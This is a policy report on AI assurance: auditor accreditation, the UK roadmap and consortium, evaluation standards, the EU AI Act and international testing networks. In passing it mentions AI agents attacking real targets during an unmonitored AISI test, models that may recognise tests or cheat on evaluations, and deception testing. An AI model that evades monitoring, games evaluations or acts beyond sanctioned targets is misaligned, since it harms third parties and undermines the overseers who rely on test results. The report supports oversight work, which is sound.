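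The United Kingdom Accreditation Service (UKAS) checks that BSI is fit to certify. Its assessors watch the certifier's staff carry out real audits. In September 2025 UKAS was doing this in Britain, the US, China and India as part of a pilot. Seven certifiers were close to accreditation and 12 more were applying. BSI (2025) announced on 17 November that it was the first to be accredited. ISOQAR had gained accreditation by March 2026, according to Manufacturing Chemist's *ISOQAR among first UK bodies to gain UKAS accreditation* (2026). LRQA has also been accredited. UKAS has since ended the pilot and now handles applications routinely.

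Other countries' accreditation bodies check UKAS. The bodies inspect one another under an arrangement long run by the International Accreditation Forum, and those that pass treat one another's accreditations as equivalent. In theory, a certifier therefore needs only one accreditation. But BSI holds three for ISO/IEC 42001, from the British, Dutch and American bodies, which it advertises as a world first (BSI, 2026), presumably because some customers still want to see the name of their own national body.

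The chain is also new. Schellman certified Anthropic in January 2025, six months before ISO/IEC 42006 came out, so nobody could have assessed Schellman against the finished standard at the time.

### What the certificate does not show

The bodies in this chain all check how an organisation works, but none of them has to test what a model can do. A developer could therefore keep its certificate even if its newest model could take over company networks, as long as the developer had and followed a process for assessing such risks. The developer also decides which parts of its business the certificate covers. Yearly visits are infrequent compared with model releases. Anthropic released three versions of Mythos between April and September 2026.

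The certificate also gives only limited information about management. *Going pro?* (Groves, Winecoff and Bogen, 2025), a paper from the Ada Lovelace Institute and the Center for Democracy and Technology, draws on interviews with 15 people who work in AI assurance, evaluation, standards or training. Many criticised ISO/IEC 42001 for assessing whether a process exists but not how good it is. One auditor said that a company could satisfy some of the criteria with either a tiny effort or an enormous one.

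For hiring software, the certificate may still be a reasonable start, as long as the bank also asks for tests of bias and accuracy.

Evaluators such as Apollo and Irregular would fit better under ISO/IEC 17025, the standard for testing laboratories. It requires a laboratory to show that its methods suit their purpose and to estimate how far its results could be wrong. A laboratory that measures lead in drinking water can do this by testing samples that contain a known amount of lead. This is much harder for an evaluator testing for deception, because nobody knows exactly how deceptive any real model is.

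### Britain's roadmap

The UK government's September 2025 roadmap identifies four obstacles to a good assurance market. The first is quality, because customers can't easily tell which services work. The roadmap cites research suggesting that as many as 38 percent of AI governance tools may use measures that could cause harm.

Skilled people are also scarce. An assurance team may need to understand machine learning, law and governance, and there is no agreement on which combination a given job requires. Research with the Alan Turing Institute found that firms train AI auditors themselves because outside courses are expensive or impractical.

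The third obstacle is limited access to information. Companies fear giving away trade secrets, and some don't know what an auditor needs. The last obstacle is limited innovation. Assurance methods have to keep up with AI, but investors have little incentive to fund new ones, and assurance firms have few opportunities to develop them with AI developers.

The government considered three ways to improve quality.

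| Option | What somebody checks | Main attraction | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Professional certification or registration | An individual's skills and conduct | Firms can show that their staff are qualified, and newcomers get a career path | It needs courses and agreement on what the job involves |
| Process certification | One procedure, such as a bias audit | Customers get a more consistent service | It is slow, expensive and hard to update |
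| Accreditation | The firm's competence and impartiality | Firms get a recognised mark that may help them sell abroad | There are few standards to judge firms against |

It chose to start with people, mainly because it thought the market was too immature for the other two. Certifying a procedure could also falsely suggest that experts agree on the right method. The roadmap cites experience with the Common Criteria, a certification scheme for cybersecurity products, where approval took six months to a year on average and many firms stayed out because of the cost.

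The plan for individuals is also cautious. It treats making assurance a regulated profession, like dentistry or law, as premature. A consortium would first write a voluntary code of ethics and a skills framework, and certification could follow, perhaps starting with auditors. The roadmap does not include certification of AI products, so it offers no way for a model to get an official mark.

Certifying individuals first suits routine audits better than frontier testing. Groves and colleagues' interviewees agreed that assurance requires technical knowledge, legal fluency and experience of managing risk, and the paper concludes that a team of specialists would do better than one generalist. Testing whether a model can break into a bank, for example, requires skilled hackers, engineers to build the model's tools and somebody to read the transcripts. A professional certificate held by one of them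 is little evidence that the others are competent.

### How large the market is

The roadmap puts the British market at £1.01 billion in 2024, measured as gross value added, which is roughly the value of what firms produce minus what they buy in. The market employed about 12,500 people. The government thinks it could exceed £18.8 billion by 2035 if the barriers to AI adoption come down, which would require growth of about 30 percent a year. Some commentary gives the date as 2030, which would require 63 percent a year.

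The forecast deserves some scepticism. DSIT's *Assuring a responsible future for AI* values Britain's mature market in cybersecurity assurance at nearly £4 billion, so AI assurance would have to become almost five times as large as that market to meet the forecast. The consortium's announcement in June 2026 repeated the £18.8 billion figure but quoted an executive of techUK, the technology trade body, who expected the market to grow six-fold in a decade. That growth would take it to only about £6 billion.

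These totals also don't show how many firms could test a frontier model. They include companies that sell software for monitoring ordinary business systems, and the roadmap says independent providers are a relatively small part of the market.

### Progress in 2026

The government launched the AI Assurance Stakeholder Consortium in June 2026, nine months after the roadmap. BCS, the professional body for computing, leads it. BCS's *Government launches new consortium to build trust in AI* lists the founding members, which include UKAS, BSI, the National Physical Laboratory (NPL), the Ada Lovelace Institute, the Chartered Quality Institute and two independent experts. techUK runs a separate advisory group for companies that build, buy and use AI.

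The consortium has one year. BCS's *AI assurance leading a new profession responsibly* sets out what it should produce in that time:

- a framework of the skills that different assurance jobs need;
- a voluntary code of ethics and a way to register the people who follow it;
- a guide to the information that each kind of assurance requires;
- advice on data standards and on making British qualifications usable abroad;
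- advice on how assurance could become a formally recognised profession.

In late September, techUK's *One year on* (2026) described work on the first three as under way. The market still had no agreed skills framework and no professional body to enforce standards.

Some members of the group could gain from the outcome of its work. BCS already registers computing professionals, had called for a register of AI assurance staff, and said in 2025 that its recommendations featured throughout the roadmap. BSI sells certification. Many people interviewed by Groves and colleagues suggested that their own organisation was best placed to certify the profession. Interviewees agreed more broadly that a government or national accreditation scheme should back whoever did it, and having UKAS in the group helps with that.

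The more serious gap is that the founders include neither AISI nor any specialist in testing frontier models. Their skills framework may therefore suit auditors of bank lending software better than people who test whether a model can sabotage research.

Certifiers have acted without waiting for the consortium. According to the roadmap, no UKAS-accredited organisation offered certificates in AI assurance skills. On 18 August 2026, UKAS accredited PECB to certify people who implement or audit ISO/IEC 42001 systems, which PECB (2026) says made it the first in the world. These certificates show that someone can implement or audit an AI management system, but they do not cover testing models.

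The £11 million fund was meant to pay for new ways of assuring highly capable AI, with a first round of applications in spring 2026. In January the government put £10.5 million into a new Centre for AI Measurement at NPL, Britain's national measurement institute (Horton, 2026, *NPL to lead new Centre for AI Measurement*). ITPro's *What the UK's new Centre for AI Measurement means* describes the centre as part of the fund. If all of the centre's money came from the fund, only £500,000 was left for everyone else. In September techUK was still asking what the fund should prioritise "as it opens for applications", which suggests that the spring round was delayed.

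Giving most of the money to a measurement laboratory could be sensible. Nobody can tell whether an evaluator is accurate without something to compare its results with, and a small testing firm is unlikely to pay for the research needed to produce it. techUK's *DSIT's AI Assurance Roadmap Takes its Next Step* (2026) describes NPL and AISI as the anchors of the roadmap's work on innovation and measurement. Their skills complement each other, since AISI knows how to look for dangerous abilities and NPL has long experience working out why two laboratories get different results. But a young firm seeking a grant to build a new testing tool may have to find funding elsewhere.

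Keir Starmer's government published the roadmap. A different government is now in office, but it has not ended the policy. House of Commons' *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026) shows that Kanishka Narayan, the minister who announced the consortium in June, is still responsible for AI and now attends Cabinet. The consortium was still working with government support in September.

But ministers' attention has moved towards security. On 12 October, Narayan told Parliament that Britain could not rely only on developers to assess their own risks (*Artificial Intelligence Policy*, 2026). He backed AISI's testing and promised to explore how British skill in hardware could help outsiders verify developers' claims. He did not mention the roadmap, the consortium or the assurance market. Later that month the Chancellor announced an extra £120 million for AISI, almost 11 times the size of the assurance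 fund, partly to develop technical standards (HM Treasury, *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI*, 2026).

Parliament may revive interest in private providers. In November, the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) listed the lack of independent verification of safety claims as one of ten gaps in Britain's rules. The committee also thought the country could become a leading exporter of AI assurance.

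### Singapore, California and the insurers

Singapore began by observing testers at work in the Global AI Assurance Pilot, which its AI Verify Foundation launched in February 2025. The pilot paired 17 organisations that used generative AI with 16 specialist testing firms. They tested finished applications rather than the underlying models. For example, a hospital that uses AI to summarise medical records needs to know whether the summaries leave out an allergy, which a general benchmark won't show.

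The pilot produced four main lessons. Testers have to work out which risks matter in each setting, because a failure that is trivial for a shopping assistant could be dangerous in a clinic. They can't expect suitable test data to exist, and usually have to create realistic and awkward cases themselves. Checking only the final answer may not be enough, so they should also check the steps in between, such as which documents the software retrieved. They can use one AI model to mark another's answers, but need to compare its marks with those people give.

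These lessons would be useful for writing a future standard because they come from testers' experience with real customers. But the pilot did not establish which of the 16 firms were competent. The organisations involved had also volunteered, so a company with something to hide would probably have stayed away.

**Licensed verification organisations** have official permission to judge AI developers. In California, Senator Jerry McNerney's bill SB 813, introduced in 2025, proposed that the state designate private bodies to set safety requirements and certify developers that met them. Early versions would have given certified developers some protection from lawsuits over harm caused by their AI. The non-profit Fathom promotes this approach. The bill did not pass that year, but the federal FRONTIER Act takes up the idea of licensing verifiers.

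Supporters expect several private bodies to update their methods faster than a regulator could, while the state keeps the power to remove a bad one. The legal protection would give developers a strong reason to take part. It would also make verifiers' mistakes more harmful, because a certificate from an incompetent verifier might make it harder for a person injured by an AI system to win compensation. If developers choose among the verifiers, the verifiers also face the pressure towards leniency described earlier.

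A firm can usually sell AI audits without accreditation from UKAS, the British accreditation body, so a firm that loses its accreditation loses customers but can stay in business. Because a licence can be a legal condition of doing the work, the state needs more confidence in its test of competence before it introduces a licence than UKAS needs before it accredits an applicant.

Accountants and insurers offer another way to check competence. The AICPA, the American accountants' professional body, sets the criteria for SOC 2 reports, which assess how a technology company protects its customers' data. Only licensed accountancy firms may sign them, so customers can rely on the profession's existing exams and disciplinary rules. In Britain, ICAEW's *Trusted AI assurance roadmap outlines three quality assurance models* (2025) argues that accountants can already apply ISAE 3000, a general assurance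 standard, to AI. ICAEW, which represents chartered accountants, acknowledges disagreement about whether this standard is enough. Accountants know how to gather evidence and stay independent, but few know how to elicit a model's hidden abilities.

The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), an American start-up, has tried to link assurance to insurance. It wrote a standard for AI agents, AIUC-1, and uses outside auditors, including Schellman. A company that meets the standard can buy cover for losses its agents cause. An insurer that has to pay claims will want to know whether its auditors are competent, and over time it should be able to see from its claims records which audits predicted losses. But AIUC profits when companies adopt the standard it wrote, and claims records will provide little evidence about disasters that have never happened.

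### Accrediting now or waiting

Unqualified firms can sell AI assurance today, and customers may not notice. BSI's announcement, *BSI first to gain UKAS and RvA accreditation to certify ISO/IEC 42001*, warned of a possible "wild west" of unaccredited providers, but BSI sells accredited certification and so has a commercial interest in the warning. A British survey cited by Groves and colleagues is better evidence of confusion. It found that 53 percent of respondents wrongly believed that AI tools must have a certificate before going on sale, and people who believe this are unlikely to ask who assessed a tool.

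Demand for assurance is also growing, and techUK reports that investors, insurers and purchasing departments increasingly ask for evidence of it. The six companies in the White House accord must engage outside auditors by the end of December, but the accord doesn't define what makes an auditor qualified. If governments wait for mature methods before checking providers' competence, the first firms to win this work may do so because of their sales teams rather than their competence.

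The case for waiting is strongest for small specialists. Accreditation takes staff time, paperwork and fees, which a large certifier can spread across thousands of clients but a team of a dozen researchers who are very good at detecting deception in models can't. BSI, ISOQAR and LRQA were all established certifiers before AI management systems existed. If buyers start insisting on accreditation, they could exclude the people who are best at frontier testing.

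Early rules can also preserve a weak method. New York City requires independent bias audits of automated hiring tools, and the audits must compare how often a tool selects people from different groups. Many of Groves and colleagues' interviewees thought this measure was a poor guide to a system's risks, and one pointed out that it ignores overall accuracy. A tool that picked applicants at random would score very well but be useless to an employer. But some interviewees thought even an imperfect law helped to make auditing normal.

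Methods for frontier models change faster still. One evaluator told Groves and colleagues that the practices for testing AI agents were "80% non-overlapping" with those for existing generative models. Someone who qualified by testing chatbots could be unprepared to test agents a year or two later. Experienced evaluators may also see no reason to sit an exam, so a certificate could come to suggest that its holder is new to the field. Groves and colleagues conclude that certification is "not a silver bullet". Their sample was small, and some interviewees had a stake in certification, but the interviewees' examples are specific enough to be persuasive.

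A reasonable compromise is to start by accrediting evaluators on practices that don't depend on the latest model. Whatever method an evaluator uses, it should keep proper records, protect secrets, contain dangerous tests and disclose who pays it. UKAS could check these practices now and charge small firms less. Certificates for technical skill should be narrower and expire sooner. Groves and colleagues recommend separate tracks for different specialisms, so that a qualification in auditing hiring software couldn't be mistaken for one in testing biological risks.

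Technical skill is easiest to judge from results. Accredited laboratories in other fields take part in proficiency tests, in which an organiser sends them all the same sample and compares their answers. For AI, the organiser could build a system with ten hidden faults and require an evaluator to find at least seven. Suppose a good team has an 80 percent chance of finding each fault and a poor team 40 percent. If the chances are independent, the good team passes 88 percent of the time and the poor one about 5 percent. Evaluators could use any method, so the test wouldn't lock them into outdated ones. A small firm would need only a few days of work to enter.

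AISI could design the faults, NPL could work out how much of the difference between teams' results was luck, and UKAS could consider the results when accrediting firms. The faults would have to change each time, or firms would train for the last test. Even then, passing would show only that a team can find the kinds of fault the designers thought of.

Accreditors also need a way to remove firms whose work gets worse. Two of Groves and colleagues' interviewees thought regulators could penalise certified people and firms that break professional norms. UKAS can suspend or withdraw an accreditation, but its assessors see only a small sample of a firm's work. If an institute re-checked audits of frontier developers, as proposed earlier, it could report any pattern of errors to UKAS.

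## Turning test methods into shared standards

UKAS can check whether an evaluator keeps good records without knowing much about AI. To check whether the evaluator's tests are any good, it needs an agreed method to compare them with, and a standard can supply one.

Standards also let public and private bodies share the work. An institute develops a method and checks that it works. A standards body writes the method into an agreed standard. Private providers then apply it to far more systems than the institute could test, and a regulator or buyer can rely on their results without repeating the tests.

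The computing budget is a good example of a test setting that could be standardised. AISI and Irregular found that agents succeed at more hacking tasks when testers let them use more computing. A hypothetical standard could require every evaluator to test at the same three budgets and report the success rate at each. A bank could then compare two firms' reports on the same model, and a firm that had tested only at the smallest budget would have to disclose that. Turning the finding into such a standard would normally take years.

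### From a research result to a vote

The finding would pass through roughly four stages. The times below are typical, and a disputed subject can take much longer.

| Stage | Who approves it | Typical time |
|---|---|---|
| Research result | The researchers and any reviewers | Weeks to months |
| Best practice | Whoever publishes it, such as an institute or trade body | Several months to a year |
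| Technical specification | A committee of a standards body | One to two years |
| Formal standard | National standards bodies | About three years |

AISI's result on budgets concerns hacking, so somebody would have to check whether it also holds in other fields, such as biology.

Best practice is advice that experienced people broadly agree on. The Frontier Model Forum's *Early Best Practices for Frontier AI Safety Evaluations* draws on interviews and workshops at the large developers in the forum. It advises evaluators to vary the wording of their prompts, because small changes can shift a score a lot, and to test the finished product as well as the model inside it. It also suggests publishing some of a test's questions and hiding the rest, so that outsiders can judge the test but developers can't train a model on all of it. The advice is sensible, but it doesn't specify how many prompt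 variations are enough, so an evaluator could claim to have followed it after trying two or 200.

A technical specification is more exact, and it suits subjects that are still changing because it needs less agreement than a formal standard. A formal standard separates requirements from recommendations, so a certifier can check line by line whether a firm complies.

Experts draft the standards, and national bodies vote on them. At the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), each participating national body, such as Britain's BSI, has one vote. A draft standard passes if two-thirds of the participating members who vote are in favour and no more than a quarter of all votes are against. In the European bodies, CEN and CENELEC, larger countries' votes count for more. Anthropic and AISI have no vote in any of these bodies, but both can send experts through a national body. This may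 matter more than having a vote, because the experts settle most of the wording before anyone votes.

### What AISI and NIST did in 2026

On 22 September the British prime minister committed the UK to working towards principles and standards for developing the most capable AI systems securely and with appropriate transparency. Three weeks later, AISI's *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) set out how the institute would help.

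The main gap AISI names is that models have improved faster than several practices for managing their risks and overseeing them. AISI is especially concerned about risks that now appear during development, and it prioritises technical practices and controls for that stage. Testing shortly before release comes too late for these risks because developers first use their best models internally for weeks or months. Anthropic's staff, for example, had Mythos Preview for at least six weeks before the public heard of it.

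AISI says it is "not seeking to mandate requirements for frontier developers". It wants to develop best practice with them and others, which could later inform formal standards. This approach suits a body that has no legal powers and depends on developers for access. But voluntary advice can become hard to ignore if insurers write it into policies or government departments write it into contracts.

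OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published two weeks before AISI's post, calls for something firmer, a requirement to produce structured safety documents before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues. (In reinforcement learning, a model learns by trial and error from rewards.) Ideally the documents would amount to a safety case, a structured argument from evidence that a system's risks are acceptable. OpenAI's early guidelines cover technical safeguards, day-to-day operations and the investigation of incidents in which a model misbehaves. They are a useful starting point for AISI, though OpenAI would find a standard based on its own practices easier to meet than its rivals would.

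Containment is another obvious candidate for a common practice, because AISI counts its July incident as one of several across the sector.

In the United States, NIST says its draft on evaluating uplift, SP 2400-801, is open for comment for 90 days, until 22 February 2027. NIST reads the comments and decides what to change without a vote, which is much quicker than getting dozens of countries to agree.

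Uplift studies badly need a common method. Results can't be compared if one evaluator gives novices two hours with a model and another gives them two weeks, or if some people had a search engine and others had nothing. A NIST document can also spread without becoming a formal standard. The international network of institutes, NAAIMES (2026), already refers evaluators of AI agents to another NIST document, AI 800-2.

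NIST has also begun to supply test material. Its AI Technology Evaluation, launched in July, provides exclusive data for grading models in selected areas, according to *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform* (Kelley, 2026). NIST has long sold chemical samples of known composition so that laboratories can check their instruments. Test data that developers haven't seen could serve a similar purpose for AI.

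The halt to CAISSI's published model assessments makes this work less secure, because people who adopt a method need to see the results that support it and know that somebody will correct its errors.

### Inspect and the Engineering Playbook

Shared software can standardise testing without a committee. AISI released Inspect, its free toolkit for evaluations, in May 2024. Testers use it to set up multi-step tasks, score the answers, compare models and keep detailed logs. Teams that use Inspect describe tasks and record results in the same way, so they can rerun each other's tests. A companion collection, Inspect Evals, contains more than 200 ready-made evaluations.

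In June 2026 AISI added the Engineering Playbook, which covers the equipment and working methods that a testing team needs around Inspect. It has five parts:

- Evaluate covers the tests themselves and how to make them repeatable.
- Isolate covers containment, which should match the danger of the test.
- Connect manages calls to the companies that supply models, including costs and records.
- Run provides the researcher's machine, data and computing.
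- Scale covers hosting the largest open-weight models on a supercomputer.

AISI hopes that other organisations will use the Playbook as a plan for building their own institutes. Some already depend on Inspect. Apollo tried it for three months and then abandoned its own system, citing "features which would take us months to build ourselves". METR has built its own testing platform on top of Inspect, and other governments use it too. These endorsements come from AISI's own announcement, but Apollo's decision to give up a working system suggests that it found Inspect useful.

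Evaluators who share a test method may all make the same mistake. Suppose three evaluators each have a 10 percent chance of missing a dangerous ability. If their errors are independent, all three will miss it in about one case in 1,000. If the errors come from a fault in software that all three use, they will all miss it in one case in ten, and their agreement will look like independent confirmation.

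Working practices can spread in the same way. AISI published the Playbook about five weeks before its agents attacked real targets during a test that nobody was monitoring live. Nothing suggests that Inspect caused the incident, but a new institute that copied AISI's arrangements that summer could have copied the same gap in monitoring.

Making Inspect's code public gives some protection against faults, because outsiders can find them, and more than 240 people have contributed to it. But public code may also help a model recognise a test, if the model's training data included that code and typical task formats. Evaluators who share the toolkit should therefore repeat a few important tests on different software. They could repeat perhaps one test in 20 and still keep most of the time Inspect saves them.

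### How a European standard gets legal force

In most countries a company can ignore a standard unless a contract or law requires it. Standards carry more weight in the EU for high-risk AI systems, such as hiring software. The AI Act sets out broad duties, such as keeping logs and managing risks, and leaves much of the technical detail to harmonised standards.

The process has five steps:

1. The Commission asks CEN and CENELEC for standards. It first did so for AI in May 2023, and the request covered ten subjects, including risk management, human oversight and cybersecurity.
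2. Experts in the two bodies' joint committee, JTC 21, write a draft.
3. National members comment and vote on the draft in a stage called the Enquiry.
4. After revisions, the members normally hold a Formal Vote, in which they can accept or reject the text but not rewrite it.
5. The Commission checks the published standard against the Act. If the standard reflects the law accurately, the Commission cites it in the Official Journal, as the European Commission's *General FAQ* explains.

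A supplier that follows a cited standard is presumed to conform to the requirements of the Act that the standard covers. If a supplier of hiring software follows a cited standard on logging, an inspector who thinks the logs are inadequate has to show that they fall short of the Act despite meeting the standard. A supplier that designs its own logging system can still be within the law, but it has to show that the system complies. The standards are voluntary, though few companies will want to pay lawyers to defend an alternative.

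The European Commission's request to the standards bodies limits the presumption of conformity to the legal requirements covered by a standard, or by the part of it that a company follows. Hiring software that meets a standard for logging is therefore not presumed to meet the legal requirement for accuracy.

For some products, standards also determine whether an outside assessment is required. Suppliers of most kinds of high-risk system, including hiring software, may assess their own systems. A company that sells remote face recognition may assess its own system only if it has fully applied harmonised standards or the Commission's substitute for them. Otherwise it must use a notified body, an independent assessor approved by a national government. A new standard could therefore reduce the work available to private assessors of these systems.

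### Late standards and new deadlines

The Commission originally wanted the standards by the end of April 2025. That October, with the work far behind, CEN and CENELEC agreed that a delayed draft that did well in the Enquiry could skip the Formal Vote. The committee would deal with members' comments in the next version. CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) calls this measure exceptional and temporary. Skipping the vote saves months, but the first version may go into use with faults that members have already pointed out.

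EN 18286, on quality management, was the first draft to reach the Enquiry, which it entered on 30 October 2025 according to CEN-CENELEC's *prEN 18286*. It appears to have had a Formal Vote anyway, which closed in June 2026. Digital Policy Alert records that the standards bodies adopted it on 12 July and that it became usable under the AI Act on 14 October, after the Commission cited it. Ingenieros.es' *La Unión Europea publica la primera norma armonizada* describes it as the first harmonised standard for managing the quality of high-risk AI.

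According to EVS, the Estonian standards body, EN 18286 helps companies show that they meet Article 17 of the Act, which requires a quality management system. Like ISO/IEC 42001, it covers how an organisation works, not how well its products perform.

The standards that deal more directly with products are further behind. CEN-CENELEC's *AI Risk Management* (2026) went out for Enquiry in May. Its *prEN 18282*, on cybersecurity, followed the same month and is planned for publication on 12 January 2027. Its *prEN 18229-1*, on logging, is planned for 30 May 2027. JTC 21's full programme has 18 published documents and 35 in preparation, according to Portail Qualité, a Luxembourg government site. Some of the published documents are technical reports, which contain no requirements.

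The EU AI Act's duties on high-risk systems were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but lawmakers postponed them in an amending law known as the Digital Omnibus. That law took effect on 27 July 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). Hiring software and other stand-alone systems now have until 2 December 2027, according to Mills's *EU AI Act Deadlines Extended to December 2027* (2026). AI built into products that already have their own safety laws has until August 2028.

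The preamble to *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) gives two main reasons. The standards were late, and so were the national bodies that would supervise companies and assessors. Together, these delays had made compliance more burdensome than expected.

Even the new deadline is tight. EN 18286 took 94 days to get from adoption to legal use. If the logging standard comes out on time and the Commission takes 94 days again, companies can rely on it from about 1 September 2027, three months before the duties apply. Suppliers that wait for the final text will have little time to rebuild their software, so most suppliers will probably have to work from the draft.

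The AI Act also allows the Commission to write "common specifications" itself if standards are late or inadequate, and these too bring a presumption of conformity. That would have preserved the original timetable only if the Commission had the technical staff to write them quickly. Postponement was easier on companies, but job applicants must wait another 16 months for these protections.

### The Code of Practice for general-purpose models

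None of these standards covers the dangers that AISI looks for in frontier models. The EU addresses them in a separate Code of Practice, whose rule on outside evaluators is one of its more demanding parts.

| | Harmonised standards for high-risk AI | Code of Practice |
|---|---|---|
| Main subject | Systems for particular uses, such as hiring | General-purpose models |
| Who wrote it | Experts in JTC 21 | Independent experts, after comments from developers, civil society and others |
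| Who approved it | National standards bodies, then the Commission | The Commission, with a board of national governments |
| Time taken | Almost 41 months from first request to first citation | About nine months |
| Legal effect | Presumption of conformity | A way to show compliance, without the presumption |

In a statement reproduced by the Future of Life Institute, the experts who led work on the Code's safety chapter describe it as one way for developers of the most advanced models to meet their duties. They also hope it can be a starting point for global standards. In Europe, the Act lets developers rely on the Code only until a harmonised standard covers the same duties.

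The Code was finished impressively quickly, partly because it left open hard questions that a formal standard would have to answer, such as how much access evaluators need.

### Whether the science is ready

Many people who test models think it is too early for formal standards. The Frontier Model Forum calls the measurement of AI safety "relatively immature" in its advice on evaluations, and its *Frontier Capability Assessments* describes its account of industry methods as only a snapshot. AISI's findings this year about computing budgets and cheating support this view.

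The usual timetable makes this worse. A committee that started work in December 2023 and took three years would be publishing now. When it started, AISI had not released Inspect, and more than two years would pass before a model took over one of AISI's simulated company networks. A standard that named a particular test as the measure of hacking skill would probably be useless by now, but companies might keep using it because the law rewarded them for it.

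The best approach is to standardise reports first, then test methods, then thresholds. Whatever the test, an evaluator can report how much computing an agent used, how many attempts it made and how the testers looked for cheating. These details should remain useful across several generations of models. Reporting them would also have exposed the weakness of many results described earlier, such as the finding that a model "failed" after five attempts on a small budget.

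In *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use*, Delaney applies this idea to models that developers run internally before release. California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the EU Code all address the risks of internal use, and Delaney proposes one reporting format that would serve all three. This would save developers from writing three versions and help officials notice when a company has left something out.

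Thresholds are much harder to standardise. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) found that 12 companies had published policies for dangerous capabilities. Every policy in METR's original 2024 study used thresholds, such as the point at which a model could help with biological weapons. *Safety Frameworks and Standards* (Ziosi, Gealy and colleagues, 2025) compares such frameworks with existing standards, which is a sensible place to look for common ground. But agreeing on a number is far harder than agreeing that a threshold should exist. How much extra pandemic risk to accept is also a political question that a committee of engineers has no special right to answer.

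Companies can satisfy some requirements of process standards with hardly any effort, as auditors have already found with ISO/IEC 42001. For example, the requirement "The evaluator shall consider the computing budget" would be worthless. A better requirement would be "The evaluator shall report the success rate at three budgets, the largest at least ten times the smallest", because auditors can check it and a committee could change the numbers later without rewriting the rest.

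### Who sits on the committees

Critics also complain that industry writes the rules. Standards work is slow and mostly unpaid. An expert who gives it one day a week for three years spends about 135 working days on it. A large developer can easily spare that much staff time, but a charity for rejected job applicants can't. Companies that send more people get more of their wording into the draft.

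JTC 21 has faced this complaint for almost two years. According to the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions, a group preparing a report on the committee met the Commission in January 2025 to ask which transparency rules applied to CEN and CENELEC and how varied JTC 21's experts were. The group later complained to the Ombudsman. On 27 November 2026, the Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, asked the Commission for greater transparency (*Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026). Her request suggests that outsiders have had too little information to judge whether companies have bent the standards in their favour.

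The postponed deadlines add to the concern, because companies can benefit from late work if their experts help set its pace and lawmakers respond to lateness by delaying the duties. There is no evidence that anyone stalled on purpose, and work on a new subject with ten parts would have been slow anyway.

The United States may give industry a larger role. According to Daws (2026), in *CFR outlines priorities for White House AI task force*, the White House's plans may see Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, let industry leaders set up their own organisation for safety and security standards. Developers would then write the standards as well as choose the auditors who apply them.

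Defenders of the committees answer that companies know how the systems work, and that a standard written without them could be impossible to follow. They can also point out that national bodies vote on a European standard, consumer and worker groups can take part with EU funding, and the Commission can refuse to cite it. The last safeguard is weaker than it looks, because the Commission compares the standard with the Act, and where the Act asks only for an "appropriate" level of accuracy, a lenient standard may pass.

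Public institutes are the best available counterweight to company influence over standards for frontier models. AISI has tested models from competing developers, so it can tell a committee when a proposed rule suits one company or wouldn't have caught a failure it has seen. Part of the extra £120 million for AISI could cover the staff time this takes. Governments could also pay academics and small evaluators for the days they spend on drafts, and publish who attended each meeting and who employs them. At £600 a day, 20 independent experts working a day a week for three years would cost about £1.6 million, little more than the estimated price of one AAL-2 audit.

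## Making one country's results usable in another

Suppose a developer wants to release a model in Britain, the EU, the US and Japan. AISI and CAISI may both want to test its hacking skills, the EU's AI Office may ask for an outside evaluation, and the developer's auditor will have questions too. Each tester needs access to the model and help from the developer's engineers, and they may report different scores for what appears to be the same skill.

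A CEPA article warns that competing national standards could leave companies with a confusing set of overlapping tests. There are also competing plans for a common forum. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wants one led by the US, Japan leads a project in the G7, and a United Nations panel has issued its own principles. The CEPA article's author holds a Google policy fellowship, and Google would have to go through those tests. But the institutes also have a reason to avoid duplication, because staff who repeat a foreign test have less time to develop a new one.

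### Comparable methods, shared results and mutual recognition

Testers have comparable methods if they measure the same thing in the same way, so that a score of 60 percent in London means the same as 60 percent in Tokyo. They share results when one gives its findings to another, which then draws its own conclusions. Under mutual recognition, each authority legally accepts the other's verdict, so a product that passes in one country needs no second test in the other. Mutual recognition without comparable methods would be reckless, because a developer could take its model to the most lenient tester.

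Since 1981, members of the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, have had to accept one another's safety test data on chemicals if the laboratory followed agreed guidelines and good laboratory practice. This stops short of full recognition, because each government still decides for itself whether a chemical is safe enough to sell.

EU law goes further for high-risk AI systems. A certificate from a notified body in one member country is valid in all of them. The AI Act also lets assessors from non-member countries do the same work if their country has an agreement with the EU. No such arrangement appears to exist for tests of frontier models.

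### The international network and its guidance

The main forum for making methods comparable is the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, which ten governments' institutes and offices formed in November 2024. Its members are Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the UK and the US. In December 2025, after a meeting in San Diego, it became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. The British press release *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* announced that the UK would coordinate the network.

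The new name describes the work better because the network compares testing methods and doesn't judge whether models are safe. Its members still have their own national interests. In February, NIST (2026) said the American centre would "continue to advocate for U.S. interests" in the network's discussions.

That month, AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations* reported that the members agreed evaluators should say why they ran a test, describe it well enough for others to repeat, report uncertainty and check how results hold up across languages. The members and companies at the San Diego meeting had not agreed on how flexible a standard report template should be, or whether every test should start from a theory of how harm would occur.

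In July 2026 the members met in Seoul and published their first joint guidance, the network's *Best Practice* (2026). It is for outside evaluators who use existing automated tests, in which software, often another AI model, marks the answers. Its most useful recommendations for comparing results are these:

- Define what the test measures before running it, and avoid tests so easy that all the best models score highly.
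- Mark every model's answers in the same way. Prompts may differ if the aim is to find each model's best performance, because a prompt that suits one model may handicap another.
- As a rule of thumb, try things out on two to five tasks, use 70 to 80 percent for tuning the prompts, and score the model only on the other 20 to 30 percent.
- Check a sample of the automated marks against human ones.
- Keep full logs, and record the model version, the settings, the code and the company that hosted the model.

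Some hosts compress a model to save money, which can make it less capable. Two evaluators using different hosts could therefore test different versions of a model under the same name.

The guidance leaves out agent tasks, attacks on safeguards and studies of human uplift, which are the tests institutes rely on most for severe risks. It also doesn't cover how to interpret results, so an evaluator could follow all of it and still leave a foreign official unsure what a score means for a decision.

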